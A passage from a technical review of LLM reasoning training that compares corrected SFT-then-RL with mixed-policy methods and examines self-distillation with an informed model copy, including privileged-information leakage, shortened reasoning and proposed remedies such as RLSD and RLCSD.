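MOER's 49.1% is slightly above the 48.2% that Zhong and colleagues report for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Many papers on mixed methods like MOER report a similar lead. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of that lead to errors in the software used for the SFT runs.

To save memory, training software usually splits a batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients. A bug in the DeepSpeed library meant that only the gradients from the first piece were used when the optimiser was kept in the computer's main memory. A smaller error in several other packages gave too much weight to tokens in pieces with few tokens. Fixing both errors raised the average SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks from 48.3% to 54.0%, over three seeds. The mixed methods ran on software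 without the DeepSpeed bug, so the bug lowered only the scores of their SFT baselines.

On the same six mathematics benchmarks, base model and training data that Zhong and colleagues used, corrected SFT alone averaged 52.2%, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 57.0%. LUFFY's paper reports 50.1%, but Limozin and colleagues got 46.3% when they reproduced it. SRFT, the best published mixed method they considered, reached 53.2%. The gap was wider with Llama 3.1 8B, where corrected SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 43.7% and the best mixed method scored 21.5%. SRFT still led by 2.6 points on three tests outside mathematics.

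Differences in evaluation can't easily explain the eight-point gap between MOER and the corrected sequence, since the two groups' reproductions of LUFFY differ by only two points. The SFT baseline in the MOER paper averaged 44.1%, which suggests that the same bugs or poorly chosen settings affected it. SFT lost 5.5 points when Limozin and colleagues used the settings from the SRFT paper, including a learning rate ten times lower.

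With enough good expert traces, then, developers seem to gain little in mathematics by blending the losses. Limozin and colleagues had about 46,000 problems, each with a verified solution by DeepSeek-R1. But with only 1,000 very hard problems and one correct trace for each, PrefixRL beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues did not test such a small, hard set, which gives SFT much less text to learn from.

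## How does steering compare with having an informed copy of the model score the samples?

An expert's solution can help to grade answers as well as to write them. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the model first answers a question without help. A copy of the model that can see the solution then reads the answer and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The model learns from its own text, as in reinforcement learning, and gets a signal at every token, as in SFT. The method has produced quick gains in several experiments, but it has also produced models that cite solutions nobody gave them, reason less and find fewer ways to reach an answer. Steered training text probably has some of these faults too, because an informed model writes it.

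### Scoring one token

Suppose the question is 17 × 24. The model has worked out 17 × 20 = 340 and now has to write 17 × 4, which is 68. The copy has read a solution that ends in 408.

| Next token | Model | Informed copy | Model minus copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| 58 | 0.40 | 0.05 | +0.35 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

One common loss at this position is KL(copy ‖ model):

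$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.50}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.40}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10}=0.39.$$

Its gradient with respect to a token's score is the difference in the last column. A training step therefore raises the score of "68" and lowers the score of "58", whichever the model wrote. GRPO uses much less information. If the model wrote "58" and got the wrong answer, GRPO would make every token of that answer less likely, including the correct 340.

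Other methods minimise KL(model ‖ copy), which is 0.61 here. This amounts to rewarding each token the model writes with the log of the ratio of the copy's probability to the model's. The reward is +0.59 for "68" and −2.08 for "58".

The same arithmetic can discourage useful behaviour. Suppose that at a later position the model gives a probability of 0.30 to "Wait", the start of a check on its work, while the copy, which was given the solution, gives it only 0.02. Training then pushes the model to check its work less, even though it won't have the solution when it is used.

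### Who writes and what the copy sees

Four methods from early 2026 apply this idea to different kinds of expert material.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced OPSD, in which the copy sees a reference solution and keeps its original weights throughout training. Robert and Qader (2026) report its results and compute use in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the field up to August 2026. OPSD generates one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while the GRPO runs in the comparison generated eight of up to 16,000. With OPSD, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7% to 43.9% at the best checkpoint, within 50 steps, but was 41.1% at the end of training. The saving in computing time is also much smaller than the saving in tokens. At an equal budget, an OPSD step for Qwen3-8B took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step 11.2, so OPSD's advantage is that it needs fewer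 steps.

SDFT, from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, gives the copy an expert demonstration. It beat ordinary SFT in chemistry and caused less forgetting, though its results were mixed compared with projected traces. SDFT also has to generate new answers during training, which SFT on fixed text does not.

SDPO, from Hübotter and colleagues, gives the copy feedback on the attempt, such as the error message from a failed program. The copy's weights slowly follow the model's. According to Robert and Qader, SDPO scored 48.8% on the coding test LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. When Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO to single hard questions at test time, it matched repeated sampling's chance of finding a solution with a third as many attempts.

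π-Distill differs from the other three because the informed copy writes the training text. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, developed it for agents that learn from a stronger model's actions when the stronger model's reasoning is hidden.

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the informed copy sees |
|---|---|---|
| OPSD | The model, unaided | A reference solution |
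| SDFT | The model, unaided | An expert demonstration |
| SDPO | The model, unaided | Feedback on the attempt |
| π-Distill | The informed copy | An expert's actions, or a hint made from them |

### A direct comparison of writing and scoring

π-Distill is a form of steering, so it allows a fairly direct test of whether an informed model is more useful as a writer or as a scorer. It uses one set of weights for the copy and the model, and the only difference between them is the hint $h$ in the prompt. Its objective has two parts. One trains the hinted policy to earn rewards while staying close to the unhinted policy. The other trains the unhinted policy on the hinted answers $y$:

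$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,h)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q,h)}\,r(q,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,h)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\big).$$

Off-Context GRPO uses the fraction as its correction. A weight $\alpha$ balances training between the two policies, with only the unhinted policy trained at $\alpha=0$ and only the hinted one at $\alpha=1$.

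Penaloza and colleagues also built a scoring version, in which the model acts without a hint and its reward is the task reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the informed copy. They tested both versions on travel planning and on simulated customer service in a shop, with expert actions from DeepSeek-V3.1. Each cell shows the travel planning score, then the customer service score, as percentages averaged over three seeds.

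| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 / 5.0 | 23.6 / 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.1 / 15.2 | 27.5 / 23.9 |
| SFT on the expert's actions and reasoning, then RL | 26.4 / 23.3 | 32.3 / 29.1 |
| Copy scores | 29.8 / 23.1 | 37.5 / 27.3 |
| Copy writes, $\alpha=0$ | 28.5 / 25.3 | 40.7 / 31.1 |
| Copy writes, $\alpha=0.5$ | 33.8 / 22.6 | 41.1 / 30.6 |
| Copy writes, $\alpha=1$ | 28.2 / 22.5 | 44.1 / 29.7 |

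With the 8B model, all three versions in which the informed copy wrote text beat the one in which it scored samples, by 2.4 to 6.6 points. Neither approach was clearly better with the 4B model. Training only the hinted policy also gave the 8B model its best travel-planning score without hints. Practice with partial solutions carries over to unguided problems in a similar way.

The two approaches worked best with different hints. Using a hint to write samples usually worked worse the more the hint changed the model's probabilities. Using a hint to score samples usually worked best with the most detailed hints, the expert's complete actions, although these gave the 8B model its worst customer-service result. Penaloza and colleagues acknowledge that these are observations across configurations. The hints also differed in several ways at once, so the results don't show which difference mattered.

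### An information gap that training cannot close

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, argue that scoring with an informed copy has a flaw in its objective. At any position, let $\pi_h$ be the copy's distribution for the next token when it sees solution $h$, $\bar\pi$ the average of these distributions over all the solutions it might see, and $\pi$ the model's own distribution. They prove that

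$$\mathbb{E}_h\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_h\,\|\,\pi)\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi)+I,$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much the solution reveals about the next token. Training can reduce the other term to zero by moving the model to the average, but it cannot reduce $I$.

For example, suppose a problem has two equally common solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry. The copy begins with algebra 90% of the time if it has read the algebraic solution and 10% of the time if it has read the other. The model cannot know which one the copy read, so the best it can do is choose each method half the time. The loss is then

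$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.37$$

in both cases, and no amount of training lowers the average further. Each example still pushes the model towards whichever solution the copy read. The pushes cancel on average, but training applies them one batch at a time. Yang and colleagues argue that once the model is near the average, these pushes dominate and teach it to guess the hidden solution from the question.

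The proof does not show that this must happen. SFT's loss cannot reach zero either, because its cross-entropy includes the entropy of the expert text, which no model can remove. And if every training question comes with one fixed solution, a large model can close the gap on those questions by memorising the solutions. It would then have learned the association between question and solution that the argument warns about, and would have no similar solution to recall for a new question.

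The experiments support the warning more directly. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads images and text. With OPSD, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell, while references to unseen material kept increasing. This *leakage* of privileged information appeared in one answer about average prices, where the model wrote that "the reference solution uses 9 values" and therefore assumed nine prices, although the prompt contained no reference solution. Later in the answer, the model's own calculation disagreed with what the reference solution supposedly said.

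The divergence between the model and its informed copy barely fell during the run, whereas the divergence between the model and a larger teacher that saw only the question fell steadily. Narrowing the signal to the copy's most likely token made leakage worse, while narrowing it to the model's own most likely token slowed leakage but didn't stop it.

The learning rate may have contributed, because OPSD ran at $10^{-5}$ and GRPO at $10^{-6}$. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used $10^{-6}$ for every method, and both OPSD and SDPO still became unstable.

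### Less hesitation and fewer routes

Pan and colleagues measured where the informed copy disagrees with the model. In mathematics, the average change in log probability was 0.263 on style tokens, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and line breaks, and 0.083 on numbers and mathematical symbols. Most of the signal therefore concerned the answer's style. The copy gave higher scores to shorter, more confident text, and the models they trained with OPSD, SDPO and related methods began to write shorter answers to mathematics problems.

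For a *thinking model*, one trained to reason at length before answering, the hesitation is often useful because it leads to checks and changes of plan. Robert and Qader report that Kaur and colleagues tested five such models and found that privileged information lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms, enough to take a score of 60% down to about 50%. The same information helped models trained mainly to follow instructions. A full demonstration gave the largest gains when the limit on answer length was low, and the effect reversed as the limit rose.

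Such losses don't always occur. Pan and colleagues ran all their models in thinking mode, and models trained with OPSD scored 0.7 to 1.0 points above the untrained model on mathematics in all four cases. But their training curves show sharp drops in reward, so those scores may come from checkpoints before the drop.

Average accuracy can also hide a loss of variety. In an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues that Robert and Qader describe, self-distillation raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-8B from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. The informed copy had seen correct answers drawn at random from the model's own successes. Most of these used the model's common methods, so training reinforced those methods and rarer ones disappeared. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities did not reveal the loss, since it was higher than in a model trained with GRPO. However,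 the chemistry model of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues kept its lead over many attempts, possibly because its informed copy saw expert demonstrations instead of the model's own answers.

### Remedies that change how the copy's score is used

Yang and colleagues propose RLSD, in which the correctness of the final answer determines whether tokens become more or less likely, and the copy determines only by how much. RLSD multiplies each token's advantage by the copy's probability for that token divided by the model's if the answer is correct, and by the inverse if it is wrong. It keeps the multiplier between 0.8 and 1.2. In the multiplication example, "58" in a wrong answer would have a multiplier of 0.40/0.05 = 8, which the limit reduces to 1.2.

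On five tests of reasoning about images, RLSD averaged 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, 52.5% for OPSD and 51.5% for the untrained model. Such a large lead over GRPO is hard to explain from RLSD's settings. At the start, RLSD averages the multiplier with 1, giving each equal weight, so it can change a token's advantage by at most 10%. The multiplier's weight falls to zero over the first 50 steps, and the remaining 150 steps are ordinary GRPO. Either small early changes had lasting effects or much of the lead is chance, and the main results include no repeat runs to help tell which.

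RLSD also does not entirely remove the copy's influence. The reward sets the direction of each token's update, but the copy changes the relative sizes of the updates, which changes their sum.

RLCSD tries to remove style from the signal. Pan and colleagues show the copy a correct solution and, separately, several wrong ones, all labelled as correct. They then subtract a token's log probability given a wrong solution from its log probability given the correct one. Suppose "Wait" has probability 0.30 without a solution, 0.02 with the correct one and 0.03 with a wrong one. The usual signal is $\ln(0.02/0.30)=-2.7$, but the contrast is only $\ln(0.02/0.03)=-0.4$, because seeing any solution makes the copy less likely to write "Wait". If "68" has probability 0.90 with the correct solution and 0.20 with a wrong one, its contrast is $\ln(0.90/0.20)=+1.5$, larger than its usual signal of +0.59. RLCSD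 uses the contrast to adjust GRPO's advantages without reversing their sign.

The comparison covers mathematics and Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying. Each cell gives the average percentage scores, first for mathematics, then for the puzzles.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 / 47.6 | 75.5 / 60.1 | 76.6 / 59.6 | 77.3 / 56.2 |
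| GRPO | 55.1 / 53.1 | 77.0 / 63.1 | 78.6 / 66.0 | 79.0 / 61.2 |
| OPSD | 52.6 / 50.3 | 76.2 / 61.9 | 77.3 / 59.0 | 78.3 / 60.7 |
| SDPO | 48.9 / 52.0 | 74.0 / 62.5 | 76.3 / 66.6 | 77.8 / 61.6 |
| RLSD | 52.3 / 51.5 | 75.8 / 66.8 | 77.7 / 68.7 | 78.1 / 59.2 |
| RLCSD | 56.5 / 60.5 | 78.4 / 68.2 | 79.1 / 69.3 | 79.1 / 66.1 |

OPSD, SDPO and RLSD all trailed GRPO on mathematics with every model, so RLSD's advantage on images did not carry over to text. RLCSD had the best average in every column, but its lead over GRPO was only 0.1 to 1.4 points on mathematics, compared with 3.3 to 7.4 points on the puzzles. The contrast between correct and wrong solutions seems to matter, since the same method with only correct solutions scored 74.8% on mathematics for Qwen3-4B, below the untrained model. This contrast requires extra scoring, because the copy scores each answer once with the correct solution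 and four times with wrong ones.

*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the model follow the informed copy less closely wherever the two disagree strongly. The training target is a weighted geometric average of the model's and the copy's probabilities, with more weight on the model's as the disagreement grows. On questions from four sciences, DemoPSD outperformed GRPO and SDPO, by up to 4.2% when the models had 16 attempts.

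However, strong disagreement does not always mean that the copy is relying on hidden information. DemoPSD measures disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. For the tokens above, this disagreement is 0.11 where the model confuses 68 with 58 and 0.09 where the copy suppresses "Wait", so DemoPSD would discount the useful correction slightly more than the harmful one.

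### Remedies that change what the copy sees

A hint can also leave out the answer. Xiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer*, used much larger models to write hints about where to look in an image and how to reason, and removed hints that gave away the answer. The copy then corrected only failed attempts. A 2-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 61.2% across nine tests, compared with 50.6% with GRPO and 44.1% with OPSD. Some of the gain may come from the larger models' knowledge, which the GRPO run did not use.

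Giving an untrained copy of the model only the final answer as a hint hardly changed its probabilities. Of the hints tested, the complete solution changed them most, and it also sharply shortened the text the copy wrote.

This complicates a rule that Robert and Qader propose, that privileged information is safe only if the model could reconstruct it in use. They rank the bare answer as the riskiest kind. In one experiment they cite, where a stronger model taught a weaker one, the bare answer lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 59.5%, while step-by-step hints raised it to 71.3%. But when a model teaches itself, the bare answer seems to neither help nor hurt much. Kaur and colleagues found that it kept the trained model close to the base model.

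A more precise option is to give the informed copy a corrected version of the model's own attempt. Robert and Qader describe a method by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic copies the correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones in the model's style. A copy that reads this version is unlikely to give the correct tokens low scores. Accuracy was 5.3 points higher than with a reference solution, but the method needs a critic that can find the mistakes.

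The copy can also help with ordinary SFT. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, train on an expert agent's text but use a hinted copy to decide how strongly to train on each turn. If a token has probability 0.2 without the hint and 0.6 with it, the hint has closed half the gap between 0.2 and 1. For a turn made up of such tokens, the target is an equal mixture of the base model's distribution and the expert's token. After this training, Qwen3.5-4B solved 59 of 89 software tasks, the same as after SFT, and kept more of its other abilities. The method trains most where the hint makes the greatest difference, which is nearly the reverse of DemoPSD's rule. It can do this more safely because the copy's probabilities are never the target.

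### Whether steered traces have the same faults

The information gap also affects SFT on text that a model wrote while it could see a solution, because this training minimises the KL divergence from the informed policy to the unaided one, and the equation above holds for whole traces as well as single tokens. This follows from the algebra, which does not show how much harm the gap causes in practice.

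Projection sampling selects for text that is probable without the solution in the prompt, so it should reduce the most obvious leakage, such as the phrase "the reference solution says". With the shortcut that Karan and colleagues use, the prompt can still influence the samples in subtler ways.

A step that the model would almost never have found is harder to remove. Suppose a 500-token solution depends on trying the number 37, which the model would choose once in 1,000 attempts. That token lowers the log probability of the trace by 6.9, or about 0.014 per token. If rewording raises the typical probability of the other tokens from 0.80 to 0.85, the log probability of the trace rises by about 30. The trace then looks much more natural, but the model is still as unlikely to choose 37 as before. Checking the final answer won't catch this, because 37 is correct.

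Such a leap does no harm if it relies on a reusable idea, such as multiplying by the conjugate, because teaching those ideas is the purpose of using expert solutions. But if the only reason to choose 37 is that it appears in the solution, SFT teaches the model to state a guess with confidence.

The clearest evidence that this can ruin a model comes from Choudhury and Sodhi's household game, where students failed almost every task after learning from the teacher that used its hidden information most freely. STaR shows a milder case, in which some of the hinted rationales were circular but the rationales still raised accuracy overall. Neither experiment used projected traces.

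π-Distill offers some reassurance about explicit leakage. Penaloza and colleagues searched for words such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged information". As training went on, these appeared in a growing share of the answers that Qwen3-8B wrote with help, but not in the answers it wrote unaided. A penalty on the words reduced their use somewhat and made no noticeable difference to performance. One possible reason for the clean unaided answers is the correction in the objective, which gives little weight to words that are likely only with the hint. SFT on guided text has no such correction. A search for keywords also cannot detect an unjustified 37. That would take a different test, such as cutting each trace just before its key step and counting how often the unaided model supplies it.

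Shortened reasoning is a more definite concern, because Xiang and colleagues observed it in text that a model wrote when given a full solution. SFT on such text could plausibly make a thinking model reason less, as self-distillation does. The main tests of projection sampling could not have shown this effect because they included no thinking models.

With methods that reveal only part of a solution, such as POPE and PrefixRL, the model should be less likely to argue towards a known answer, because it has to find the remaining steps and the answer itself. It may still start from an idea it would not have had on its own.
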